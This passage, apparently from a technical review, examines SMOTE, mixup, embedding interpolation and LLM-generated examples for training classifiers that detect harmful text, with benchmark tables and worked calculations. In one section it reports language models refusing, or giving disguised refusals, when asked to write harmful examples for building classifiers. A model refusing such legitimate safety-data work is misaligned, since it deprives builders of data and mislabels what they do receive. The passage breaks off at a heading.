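Oversampling slightly raises the predicted odds of harm for typical cases and greatly lowers them for atypical ones. Correcting for the base rate cannot reverse this because it multiplies every case's odds by the same number, while the factor in the table depends on how unusual the case is.

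But a lower score does not always mean a missed case. In this example, both classifiers give higher scores to higher values of x throughout the range where cases occur, so they rank exchanges identically. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier trained on contracted data catches 92.0% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless ones, compared with 93.3% and 6.7% for the other classifier. Slightly lowering the threshold of the classifier trained on contracted data makes both flag the same exchanges.

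With many features, oversampling can also change the ranking. For example, the data might include 100 additional independent features on which harmful and harmless exchanges do not differ. A classifier that models the spread of each class would still learn the misleading cue described earlier, that harmful examples lie close to their mean, and this would add noise to every score. If the classifier learned the contracted distribution perfectly, its AUROC would fall from 0.98 to about 0.94, and changing the threshold would not recover the difference. This is close to a worst case because it assumes the greatest contraction that SMOTE's formula allows and a harmful class made up entirely of synthetic examples.

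### Linear boundaries and nearest neighbours

Many classifiers do not model the spread of each class separately. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, places its boundary using the mean of each class and one estimate of variance for both. SMOTE leaves the mean roughly where it was. If the real variance is 1 for every feature and the synthetic harmful class has a variance of 2/3, the pooled estimate for balanced data is 5/6, and the weight on every feature grows by a factor of 1.2. Because all the weights grow together, the boundary and the ranking stay the same, but the scores become more extreme than the evidence justifies. Blagus and Lusa found that SMOTE hardly affected diagonal linear discriminant analysis in their simulations or on gene-expression data. A linear probe may also be little affected by the reduced variance, although its builder would still have to correct for the class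 share.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers go wrong in the opposite direction when there are many features, and Blagus and Lusa found this on real data as well as in their simulations. One of their datasets holds 247 breast tumours, 34 of them from the rarer of two types, with measurements of 22,283 genes. They classified each tumour by its single nearest neighbour:

| Training data | Rare type correct | Common type correct | AUROC |
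|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 92.5% | 0.61 |
| SMOTE | 99.6% | 15.6% | 0.58 |
| Undersampled | 76.1% | 74.2% | 0.69 |

A safety classifier that behaved like the one in the middle row would miss almost no harm, typical or atypical, but it would be useless because it would flag most harmless traffic. With five neighbours instead of one, SMOTE also lowered AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67, so adjusting the threshold would not have undone all the damage. SMOTE helped these classifiers when Blagus and Lusa reduced the data to the genes that differed most between the classes before applying it.

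Whether similarity among synthetic examples makes a classifier miss atypical cases depends on the classifier. This effect is most plausible for methods that estimate the shape of the harmful class, such as quadratic discriminant analysis, and least plausible for linear classifiers and for nearest neighbours in high dimensions.

### Where SMOTE helps

The best evidence for SMOTE comes from simple learners. Kovács (2019), in *An empirical comparison and evaluation of minority oversampling techniques*, tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 imbalanced datasets with four learners. As Intharah and colleagues report, plain SMOTE scored higher on average than no oversampling for every learner and every measure. AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 with a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 with a decision tree. The best of the more elaborate variants for each learner beat plain SMOTE by only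 0.003 to 0.009. Kovács did not test strong ensembles of trees, class weights or tuned thresholds.

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, did include stronger learners and tuned thresholds. They trained seven classifiers on 73 datasets, with and without five kinds of oversampling, and repeated each experiment seven times with different splits. They dropped 48 datasets on which a strong classifier already scored almost perfectly, since nothing could improve much there. When they chose settings on separate validation data, average AUROC came out as follows:

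| Classifier | No oversampling | Copying | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.804 |
| Support vector machine | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| Decision tree | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.880 |
| CatBoost | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.887 |

The decision tree results support Chawla and colleagues' original case for SMOTE, because synthetic points improved the tree's ranking of cases while copying did not help. The neural network gained far more from SMOTE, but copying gave it nearly the same gain. Elor and Averbuch-Elor had trained it on unscaled data, which may explain its poor performance before oversampling, though they say that a rerun with normalised data gave similar results. CatBoost, another method based on boosted trees, did best without any oversampling, and no weaker learner caught up with it after SMOTE.

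How much oversampling appears to help also depends on how researchers choose settings. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor picked the settings that did best on the test data, SMOTE and its variants improved every classifier, including the strong ones. They point out that Kovács and the original SMOTE paper chose settings this way. Oversampling adds settings to choose from, so it has more chances to do well on the test data by luck.

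SMOTE also helps when a classifier keeps its default threshold. Elor and Averbuch-Elor measured F1, which combines precision and recall. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, SMOTE raised CatBoost's F1 from 0.444 to 0.529. Tuning the threshold on validation data, without oversampling, raised it to 0.532. They recommend tuning because it takes less computing power, and oversampling when the threshold cannot be changed. In that case, they found that simply copying rare examples worked as well as SMOTE for strong classifiers.

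Probes are more like the weaker learners in these experiments than like CatBoost, which is a reason not to dismiss SMOTE for safety classifiers based on results from boosted trees. However, embeddings have many more features than most of these datasets.

### What the choice of measure hides

Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark for the November 2026 survey, with six learners on 110 datasets and the same cross-validation splits for every method. SMOTE ran successfully on 106 of the datasets, which gave 636 combinations of dataset and learner. They compared SMOTE with no resampling on several measures, including G-mean and PR-AUC. G-mean is the square root of the product of recall and the share of harmless cases that the classifier does not flag. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so unlike AUROC it depends on how rare harmful cases are.

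| Measure | Combinations in which SMOTE beat no resampling |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

SMOTE clearly improves G-mean, makes no difference to AUROC, and lowers PR-AUC more often than not. It also worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 combinations. Intharah and colleagues attribute this pattern to the moved threshold. If the scores of the two classes are normally distributed with equal variance, the threshold with the highest G-mean lies midway between the class means, which is where balanced training puts the threshold. G-mean also does not include precision. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the stricter threshold raised precision from 8% to 55% but lowered G-mean from 0.95 to 0.77.

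Wainer (2018), in *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies*, tested six strategies on 58 datasets with eight performance measures and reported that the best strategy depends on the measure. A builder who reads that SMOTE improved a classifier needs to know which measure improved and what SMOTE was compared with.

In the survey's benchmark, tuning the threshold did better than SMOTE even by G-mean, with a median lead of 0.039 for random forests and 0.040 for gradient boosting, another method that combines trees. Class weights did not differ significantly from SMOTE with either learner in AUROC, PR-AUC, G-mean or Brier score.

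Sakho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Random forests without any rebalancing had the highest PR-AUC on 11 of their 13 datasets. When they removed minority examples to make the imbalance more extreme, rebalancing began to help in some cases. On a dataset of speech sounds cut down to about 40 minority examples, SMOTE raised PR-AUC from 0.198 to 0.224, while copying minority examples raised it only to 0.200. This case is closer to the situation of a builder with few harmful examples than most of the benchmark results are.

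More capable models may need SMOTE even less. Intharah and colleagues tested TabPFN-3.5, a foundation model for tables that was pretrained on many artificial datasets and predicts the labels of a new table directly from its labelled rows. On 38 tasks, adding SMOTE points lowered its AUROC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032. Without SMOTE, it ranked cases better than random forests or gradient boosting did. Intharah and colleagues did not try copying rare cases or using class weights with this model, so we can't tell from their result whether the changed class share or the synthetic points caused the loss. On the one dataset where Andersen and colleagues used a version of TabPFN, copying lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.75 and SMOTE lowered it to 0.77, which suggests that the loss can occur without synthetic points.

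### How much of the damage comes from sameness

Comparing SMOTE with copying isolates the effect of the synthetic points, because both methods change the class share by the same amount. SMOTE did slightly better in the survey's benchmark. Copying had a lower G-mean with random forests, by a median of 0.010, and a lower AUROC with gradient boosting, by 0.004. The differences in PR-AUC and Brier score were not significant. With random forests, SMOTE lowered PR-AUC by 0.006 compared with no resampling, but copying and class weights lowered it by about the same amount, so the changed class share is a more likely cause than the synthetic points.

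The clinical data show slight signs of an effect specific to SMOTE. Andersen and colleagues report a calibration slope for each model, which is the multiplier that would make its log odds match the outcomes. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. Changing the class share adds a constant to the log odds and so doesn't affect the slope, but contraction should lower it, to 1/1.2, or 0.83, for a linear model under the assumptions above. The table gives the median slope across their 15 models and the typical change in AUROC they report.

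| Training data | Median calibration slope | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | |
| Undersampled | 0.91 | −0.004 |
| Copied | 0.89 | −0.002 |
| SMOTE | 0.74 | −0.01 |

The slope was lower after SMOTE than after copying in 13 of the 15 models, including all five logistic regressions. Contraction, which reduces variety, could explain this. So could a failure of class fidelity, because SMOTE interpolated between categories and laboratory values and produced patients who could not exist. Andersen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the loss of calibration.

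The variant by Sakho and colleagues that draws points from a fitted normal distribution provides a more direct test. Its points vary as much as randomly chosen members of the seeds' neighbourhoods, so it loses no variance under the assumptions that imply a loss of up to a third for SMOTE. On the six datasets where rebalancing helped most, the variant's average PR-AUC was 0.409, compared with 0.391 for SMOTE, 0.395 for copying and 0.388 for no rebalancing. The differences were largest on a dataset of Californian house prices with about 100 minority examples, where PR-AUC was 0.298 without rebalancing, 0.277 with copying, 0.242 with SMOTE and 0.322 with the variant. These results are what one would expect if SMOTE did worse because its points vary too little. But the variant also uses more neighbours and can place points outside the convex hull, and it did worse than SMOTE on two of the six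 datasets.

Most of the measured damage to calibration therefore comes from the change in class share, which a builder can largely correct or avoid. The reduced variety of synthetic cases may account for some overconfidence and for a loss of around 0.01 AUROC in the clinical data, but the survey's larger benchmark shows no average loss relative to copying. These estimates may be too low for safety classifiers that use embeddings, because half of the datasets in the literature that Intharah and colleagues audited have nine or fewer features, and contraction is weaker with so few features. Intharah and colleagues did include five datasets with at least 100 features. On these, SMOTE beat no resampling by AUROC in 18 of 30 combinations and by PR-AUC in 9, much the same pattern as before.

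None of these benchmarks reports results separately for atypical members of the rare class, and an average can hide a serious failure on those cases. Suppose 5% of harmful cases belong to an unusual subtype, and SMOTE lowers the chance that the classifier ranks such a case above a harmless one from 0.8 to 0.6. If nothing else changed, overall AUROC would fall by 0.01.

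## Interpolating between harmful texts

Most safety classifiers use embeddings or activations at some stage, so a builder can run SMOTE on harmful texts just as on bank transactions, and the earlier calculations about contraction and copying apply directly. But "harmful" covers several unrelated things, so a point between two harmful texts may not be harmful.

### Words have no midpoint

A language model's tokenizer gives each token an arbitrary number. If "knife" is token 5,000 and "garden" is token 9,000, the token halfway between them, 7,000, might be "Tuesday". Small edits to a text can also change its label. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning, whereas a slightly rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat. In *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021) call a change label-preserving if the example stays in its class,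 and they note that general rules for such changes are hard to find in text. Methods that work on many kinds of data mostly operate on the numbers a model computes from the data.

An embedding model tends to place texts with similar meanings close together, so the average of two embeddings is a point that a classifier can read and that may have an intermediate meaning. It need not be the embedding of any actual text. A builder can do three things with it:

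- Train the classifier on the point itself, with the label "harmful".
- Decode the point into a new text with a language model.
- Replace the point with the real text whose embedding is nearest.

Many embedding models scale every embedding to length 1, which puts all real texts on the surface of a sphere. Synthetic points interpolated between them lie inside the sphere. If two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the point halfway between them has a length of only 0.87. A classifier trained on these points could learn that short embeddings are harmful, which is useless for real texts because they all have length 1. Rescaling the synthetic points to length 1 removes this cue.

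### When the midpoint of two harmful texts is harmless

SMOTE labels a new point harmful because its seed and partner are harmful. That label is always correct if the harmful region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, note that joining two convex conditions with "and" gives another convex region, while joining them with "or" may not. Most definitions of harm join their conditions with "or". For example, a text is harmful if it is a threat, a slur, or advice on making a weapon.

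The friendly remark "People like you should come round more often" shares wording with both the threat "I will come round and break your windows" and the slur "People like you are vermin", so an embedding model might place it between them. Suppose embeddings have two entries, and a text is a threat if the first is at least 3 and a slur if the second is at least 3. The threat is at (4, 0), the slur at (0, 4) and the remark at (2, 2). Each kind of harm occupies a convex region, but only the first and last quarters of the line from the threat to the slur are harmful. SMOTE would label the whole line harmful, so half of the synthetic points made from this pair would have the wrong label.

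When each kind of harm has many examples, SMOTE mostly avoids interpolating between different kinds, because the nearest neighbours of a threat are probably other threats. Rare kinds, which most need extra examples, get less reliable ones. If the data contain only three slurs, each slur has only two others as possible neighbours, so at least three of its five nearest neighbours must be something else. If half of each line between different kinds is harmless, at least 30% of the points made from slurs are mislabelled. For a kind of harm with a single example, the figure is 50%.

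These mislabelled points would mainly cause false alarms. A flexible classifier could learn that threats and slurs occupy separate regions, but the synthetic points fill the gap between them and train it to flag friendly remarks. A linear probe flags everything on one side of a flat boundary, so if it flags both the threat and the slur, it flags everything between them, with or without SMOTE. The wrong labels therefore probably do less additional damage to a linear probe.

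Tětková and colleagues measured how often such lines leave a class. They took pairs of examples a network had assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their internal representations, and ran each point through the rest of the network. The score for a class is the share of points that the network still assigns to it. They tested images, audio, movement data, blood-cell images and text. For text, they used the language model RoBERTa and 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 forum posts on 20 topics. The classes were approximately convex in every domain, and generally more so after the network had been fine-tuned to recognise them. In the last layer, convexity is guaranteed, because the usual final step of a classifier can only produce convex regions.

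This offers limited reassurance, because the network itself assigns the labels along the line. A perfect score means that the network's prediction stays the same between two examples, but that prediction could be wrong everywhere in the middle. A forum topic is also a single category, while harmful text covers several. A safety classifier with a separate output for each kind of harm could have a convex region for threats and another for slurs, with harmless text between them.

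*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports a similar result for images. The straight line between two random images that the network put in the same class overwhelmingly stayed in that class, but one line crossed the regions of four other classes. Neither study tested harmful texts, so the share of harmless midpoints in real safety data remains unknown.

### Mixing the labels as well

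Builders can also make the label less certain. Bayer and colleagues use "safety" to mean the chance that a method's changes preserve the label, and suggest including this chance in the label when it is known. In the example with three slurs, a builder could label the points made from slurs 0.7 instead of 1. The builder would need people to read texts to estimate how many points are mislabelled, which is impossible for points that correspond to no text.

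Mixup is a related method that always mixes labels. It draws two examples from the whole training set, whatever their classes, and applies the same weights to the inputs and the labels:

x_new = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, y_new = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j.

If a harmful text has a weight of 0.7 and a harmless one 0.3, the new point gets the label 0.7. Training on such points tends to make the classifier's score change gradually between examples.

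But mixup doesn't solve the problem of the threat and the slur. Both have the label 1, so every mixture of them also has the label 1. If the classifier has separate outputs for threats and slurs, the midpoint is labeled half threat and half slur, with no harmless share. Mixup also leaves the overall proportion of harmful labels unchanged. If 1% of the examples are harmful, the average label after mixing is still 0.01. Only about one pair in 10,000 consists of two harmful texts, while about 2% of pairs combine a harmful text with a harmless one. Mixup therefore smooths a classifier's scores, but a builder who wants more harmful examples needs another method.

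### Training a probe on the points

For a linear probe, we can calculate how interpolation differs from copying. The probe's log odds for a synthetic point are a weighted average of its log odds for the seed and the partner. Suppose the log odds are 3 for a typical threat and −1 for an unusual one, so the probe misses the unusual one at a probability threshold of 0.5. The logistic loss in training is then 0.05 for the typical threat and 1.31 for the unusual one.

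The average loss is 0.68 with equal numbers of copies of the two threats, and 0.44 with synthetic points spread evenly along the line between them. The average loss on interpolated points can never exceed that on copies in this comparison, because the logistic loss is convex. Training on SMOTE points therefore pushes the probe less to correct its mistake on the unusual threat than training on copies does.

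This mechanism could make even a linear classifier favour typical harm. It does not arise in linear discriminant analysis, and it almost disappears when the probe already scores both threats highly. The real unusual threat also remains in the training data. Existing experiments don't isolate the effect, so we don't know how much it matters in practice.

### Experiments on toxic comments

*CoGate-LSTM* (Mohammad, 2025) applied SMOTE to embeddings of toxic comments. The dataset has 159,571 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and six labels, including "threat", which applies to about 0.3% of the comments. The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. The full system scored 0.881. It scored 0.872 without SMOTE and 0.839 without a component that scales word embeddings by their similarity to a learned toxic direction.

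SMOTE's contribution of 0.009 is small, though the system also used a loss function that gives more weight to rare and difficult cases, which may have reduced SMOTE's benefit. Mohammad did not compare SMOTE with copying. The formula in the paper draws seed and partner from a single set of toxic comments, which leaves unclear what label a point between a threat and an obscenity should get. The paper also gives conflicting scores for some simpler systems, such as a macro F1 for logistic regression of 0.789 in one place and 0.9405 in another. These results are weak evidence that SMOTE helps with toxic comments, and the comparison without SMOTE gives no separate result for threats.

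In an earlier study, *Statistical Analysis of Perspective Scores on Hate Speech Detection*, Mansourifar, Alsagheer and colleagues (2021) used features that a person can interpret. They represented each tweet by its scores from Perspective, a Google service that rates comments from 0 to 1 for attributes such as threat, insult and identity attack. They oversampled one dataset with SMOTE and Borderline-SMOTE, trained six kinds of classifier on it and tested them on another. Oversampling raised recall and F1 for all six classifiers, but precision for only three.

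Hate speech makes up 5.8% of the tweets in the training dataset but about a third of those in the test dataset. Balancing the training data brings its share much closer to that of the test data, so copying hateful tweets or lowering the threshold might have produced the same improvement. The features also illustrate the problem with midpoints. If one comment scores 0.9 for threat and 0.1 for identity attack, and another has the reverse scores, their midpoint scores 0.5 for both, which could easily describe a heated but acceptable comment.

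Developers of current safety classifiers also have simpler options than interpolation. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports on five classifiers fine-tuned on prompt-response pairs, only 3.6% of which were harmful. It compares six training strategies, including a weighted loss, oversampling and undersampling, but lists no interpolation method. The strategy for each classifier was chosen based on performance on validation data.

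### Experiments on other texts

Larger comparisons of interpolation methods use texts about other subjects. Choudhary, Thiels and Salehinejad (2025), in *Synthetic Feature Augmentation Improves Generalization Performance of Language Models*, tested SMOTE, Borderline-SMOTE, ADASYN, copying and a variational autoencoder (a neural network that learns to generate new embeddings) on embeddings of film reviews and news articles. They removed examples to create rare classes of 8 to 1,024 texts, trained a small neural network on the enlarged data and measured its accuracy. They report that SMOTE consistently improved accuracy and did better than the autoencoder.

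However, the test sets were balanced, so any method that balances the training data would move the classifier's threshold closer to the right one for the test. The gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for a safety classifier, because harmful cases are rare in the text it has to classify.

In *A comprehensive evaluation of oversampling techniques for enhancing text classification performance*, Taskiran, Turkoglu and colleagues (2025) compared SMOTE with 30 other methods, including copying existing examples, on embeddings from the language model MiniLMv2. They used six classifiers and two datasets, one of questions sorted by type of answer and one of short texts sorted by emotion. The rarest question type had 86 of the 5,452 training examples. Support vector machines already performed so well on the original data that oversampling improved them little.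 This agrees with the results on tabular data, where strong classifiers gained least from SMOTE.

*The Optimization of a Natural Language Processing Approach for the Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* describes using SMOTE on longer embeddings, with 1,536 entries, but warns that SMOTE works best with fewer than 1,000 features and may distort such data. However, the mathematics of contraction gives no reason for a sharp limit at 1,000.

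### Decoding a point into text

A builder who turns interpolated points into text can read the results and discard the harmless ones. *SMOTExT* (Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues, 2025) adapts DeepSMOTE, which turns interpolated points into images, to produce text instead.

The method converts two texts into 4,096-entry embeddings and takes a randomly weighted average of them. It passes the average to xRAG, a language model trained to accept a document's embedding in place of a token and to restate the document's content. The result is a new text with features of both originals. The published procedure has no nearest-neighbour step, so the two texts can be very different even if they belong to the same class.

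One demonstration blended two invented medical records, one describing a 24-year-old with a sore throat and the other a 78-year-old with diabetes who had survived a heart attack. A blend of the two can describe a plausible patient and still be a poor example of either condition. Bystroński and colleagues acknowledge that a blend of two texts from the same class is not guaranteed to belong to that class.

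They tested the method on selected topics from 20 Newsgroups. A classifier trained on 1,000 real posts had a macro F1 of 0.838. Adding 2,600 synthetic posts raised this to 0.840, and training on the synthetic posts alone gave 0.804. They report no repeated runs or error bars, so the gain of 0.002 could be due to chance.

The score of 0.804 is more informative, because the classifier would probably have done much worse if most of the synthetic posts had belonged to the wrong topic. But 2,600 synthetic posts helped less than 1,000 real ones. The topics were also chosen to be far apart in meaning, so a blend of two posts on one topic is unlikely to resemble a post on another. Harmful and harmless texts can be much closer. For example, a newspaper report that quotes a threat shares most of its content with the threat.

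Decoding also weakens the connection with SMOTE. The new text's embedding may lie some distance from the interpolated point, so the spread of the decoded texts depends on both the interpolation and the language model, which can add or remove variety. The same is true when a builder steers a model's activations during generation, as Deshpande and colleagues do.

### A benchmark in which real texts did best

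The third use of an interpolated point is to look up the nearest real text. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, calls this EmbSMOTE and compares it with ten other ways to enlarge a set of texts. Three of the others are simple:

- EDA replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words at random.
- AEDA inserts random punctuation marks.
- Back-translation translates a text into German and back into English.

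Six more methods use the language model Llama-3.1-8B to write new examples, for instance by paraphrasing existing ones or working from descriptions of a class. The last method, VoidGen, finds sparsely populated regions of the embedding space and has the model write texts for them.

Inoshita tested the methods on seven datasets, five times each with different random seeds. Each training set had 5,000 real texts, and each method added about 5,000 more. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model. On the three datasets with classes of similar size, the choice of method made almost no difference. The table shows macro F1 for the other four. Emo and the two GoEmotions datasets contain short texts labelled by emotion, and TREC contains questions. In GoEmotions-28, the most common of the 28 classes has 528 times as many examples as the rarest.

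| Method | Emo | TREC | GoEmotions-13 | GoEmotions-28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added texts | 0.801 | 0.903 | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| EDA | 0.861 | 0.955 | 0.590 | 0.277 |
| AEDA | 0.869 | 0.954 | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| Back-translation | 0.850 | 0.961 | 0.595 | 0.277 |
| EmbSMOTE | 0.860 | 0.958 | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| Six language-model methods | 0.815–0.832 | 0.931–0.955 | 0.521–0.560 | 0.203–0.257 |
| VoidGen | 0.836 | 0.964 | 0.557 | 0.216 |

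All six language-model methods did significantly worse than EmbSMOTE on GoEmotions-28. VoidGen's score on that dataset comes from a single run because the program crashed in the other four. Inoshita concludes that class fidelity matters more than surface diversity. EmbSMOTE returns only real texts from the right class, so it introduces no new labelling errors, while a language model may write a text that expresses an emotion other than the one requested.

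EmbSMOTE, however, is much closer to copying than to interpolation. It adds the real text nearest to a point between a seed and its partner, which will often be the seed or the partner. Only 58% to 61% of the texts it added were distinct, while drawing 5,000 texts at random with replacement from a set of 5,000 would give about 63%. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well a classifier learns from interpolated embeddings. EmbSMOTE avoids the problem of harmless midpoints because it never adds a midpoint to the training data.

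The large improvement over no added texts may also come from longer training. Every classifier went through its training data three times in batches of 32, so adding texts to go from 5,000 to 10,000 doubled the number of training steps from about 470 to about 940. AEDA, which adds only punctuation, gained nearly as much as EmbSMOTE. A fair test would include plain copies of the original texts or twice as many passes through them, and Inoshita's benchmark has neither.

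EmbSMOTE and the language-model methods had about the same number of training steps, so unequal training cannot explain the gap between them. But every EmbSMOTE step used real texts, while about half of the other methods' training material came from Llama. If the classifier still had much to learn from the real texts, seeing them again may have been more useful than seeing new, lower-quality ones. That would be a disadvantage of the synthetic texts in this experiment, but it might shrink or disappear with longer training.

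### Class fidelity and surface diversity

Inoshita's explanation is plausible, but he did not test it directly. He measured the share of distinct texts, the breadth of vocabulary, two kinds of length and how evenly the added texts were spread over the classes. None of these shows whether a text belongs to its class. In plots of the embeddings, many texts written by Llama lie away from the real ones, which could mean that they express the wrong emotion or that they have a different style. One method produced texts two to four times as long as the originals. Some methods also evened out the class sizes, so the comparison mixes differences in class size with differences in the texts.

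The results on diversity are mixed as well. Within datasets, macro F1 had a weak negative correlation with the share of distinct texts (−0.17) but a positive one with breadth of vocabulary (0.51). This suggests that counting distinct texts is a poor way to judge synthetic data, but it doesn't show that variety is unimportant.

The outcome also depended on the language model. When Inoshita replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B in CIEGAD, which uses clusters of real texts to guide the writing, CIEGAD's score on GoEmotions-28 rose from 0.229 to 0.281, no longer significantly different from EmbSMOTE's 0.292. On GoEmotions-13 it rose from 0.521 to 0.545, still well below EmbSMOTE's 0.597. Both language models are small by 2026 standards, and Inoshita accepts that larger ones might change the conclusions.

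The benchmark is least informative where data are scarcest. Inoshita repeated part of it on GoEmotions-13 with smaller training sets:

| Real texts | EmbSMOTE | CIEGAD with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.184 | 0.200 |
| 2,000 | 0.394 | 0.380 |
| 5,000 | 0.597 | 0.521 |

He interprets the first two rows as a small advantage for language models when there are few examples. But the differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was at least 0.023 for both methods in these rows. With 500 real texts, training lasted only about 100 steps, and a macro F1 below 0.08 means the classifier had barely learned the task.

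None of the seven datasets concerns harmful content, and none of the tests involves people trying to avoid detection. The individual classes of GoEmotions-28 are still relevant, because some have only a handful of examples, as a rare kind of harm might. For six emotions, including grief, relief and embarrassment, F1 was zero in every run with EDA, AEDA, back-translation and EmbSMOTE, which means the classifier did not correctly recognise a single new case. Only methods in which a language model wrote new text did better. CIEGAD and VoidGen occasionally scored between 0.07 and 0.33 on one or more of these classes. Raising one class from 0 to 0.2 adds only 0.007 to macro F1 over 28 classes, but for a builder with three examples of a dangerous kind of misuse, that gain could matter more than the average.

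## Harmful examples written by language models

Language models may have helped with the rarest emotions because their output draws on what they learned in training as well as on the examples the builder supplies. A builder who gives a language model three slurs and asks for more may get one aimed at a group that none of the three mention. The new slur's embedding can lie well outside the convex hull of the original embeddings, where SMOTE cannot place a point.

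Generated texts that lie outside the hull can still lack variety. The model samples each answer from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of the prompt. If it writes about a certain kind of harm in one of every 1,000 answers on average, a batch of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The builder can generate more text, or ask for that kind of harm by name if they know it exists.

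### Where the sameness comes from

Developers usually train a language model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that annotators tend to favour the answer that was already more probable, even when both are equally correct. Training on such preferences makes common answers more common. Suppose this training squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. A model that wrote about four kinds of harm 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time would then write about them 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.7% of the time.

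According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety but preference training reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each got answers that all meant the same thing. Many of those questions have a single right answer, so the figures may overstate the loss of variety for open-ended requests. Repetition can also come directly from the training data. Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern in models' fiction, involving a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories used to train one open model.

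The prompt narrows the output further. If it lists ten categories of harm, the answers will mostly fall into those ten. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that direct requests to GPT-4o produced conversations that relied too much on specific words to signal high stakes. A safety classifier trained on such text could learn to detect those words instead of the harm.

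When language models refuse to write harmful examples, the training data loses some kinds of harm and can gain wrong labels. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models the same 155,380 prompts, each asking for a short monologue in which a fictional character talks about one of 34 identity groups. Llama-3.1-8B gave usable answers to 99.2% of the prompts, and Claude 3 Haiku to 12.3%. After a keyword filter for open refusals, a second check found that a further 8.6% of outputs were disguised refusals, such as answers that discussed hate speech in the abstract. If a builder labels these answers harmful because the prompt asked for harm, the classifier learns to flag the careful answers that an operator wants.

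The models that did answer also differed in how hateful their text was. Half of the prompts asked for positive views, so most answers were harmless by design. Even so, the three commercial models supplied 20% of all the texts but only about 5% of the texts judged hateful. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes an experiment in which leading chatbots were reluctant to write examples of some categories of harm. *ToxiGAN* (2026) suggests that such limits explain why text from language models helped classifiers recognise hate less than text from its own generator did.

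Each of these causes has a rough counterpart in SMOTE:

| Cause in generated text | Counterpart in SMOTE | What is lost | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable answers keep recurring | Averaging pulls points towards the middle of the class | Unusual cases | The commonest idea takes a larger share than in real data |
| The prompt names only some kinds of harm | No point falls outside the convex hull | Whole kinds of harm | Real cases of some kind have no generated match |
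| One style and length | Points lie on a few lines | Variety of wording | A classifier can tell generated harmful texts from real ones |
| Refusals and softened answers | Points fall in harmless gaps between kinds of harm | Correct labels, and the kinds that models refuse most | People read a sample and disagree with the labels |

SMOTE's loss of variance follows from its formula and, under the earlier assumptions, is at most a third. A language model has no such limit, since it could in principle write the same text every time. Its output could also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models, on some datasets, gave more varied output than the data they were trained to match. A builder therefore has to measure the loss for each model and prompt.

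### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of many language models. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. The average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. Pairs of answers chosen at random from all the requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

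Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison. Two answers to "Write a metaphor about time" share a topic and a format even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas but responded to the same request, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. It is unclear how much of it is peculiar to language models, because neither group has a reliable set of human answers to the same requests.

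Counting distinct ideas shows variety more clearly than cosine similarity does. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The answers also included 36 other comparisons, most of them rare. Among the 617 answers that offered one metaphor, the river's share was 85%, and the overall variety was equivalent to fewer than two equally common metaphors.

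If generated phishing emails were distributed the same way, most would be of one kind, perhaps a fake message from a bank, with a few of many other kinds. Because the set would include the rare kinds, a builder could keep more of them and fewer of the common one. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors, which suggests that asking for a list of different examples may produce ideas that repeated single requests miss. Rewording the prompt helped less. The strongest rewordings, such as telling the model to avoid the obvious metaphor, cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of the answers that could be classified, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

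### Steering a model towards violations

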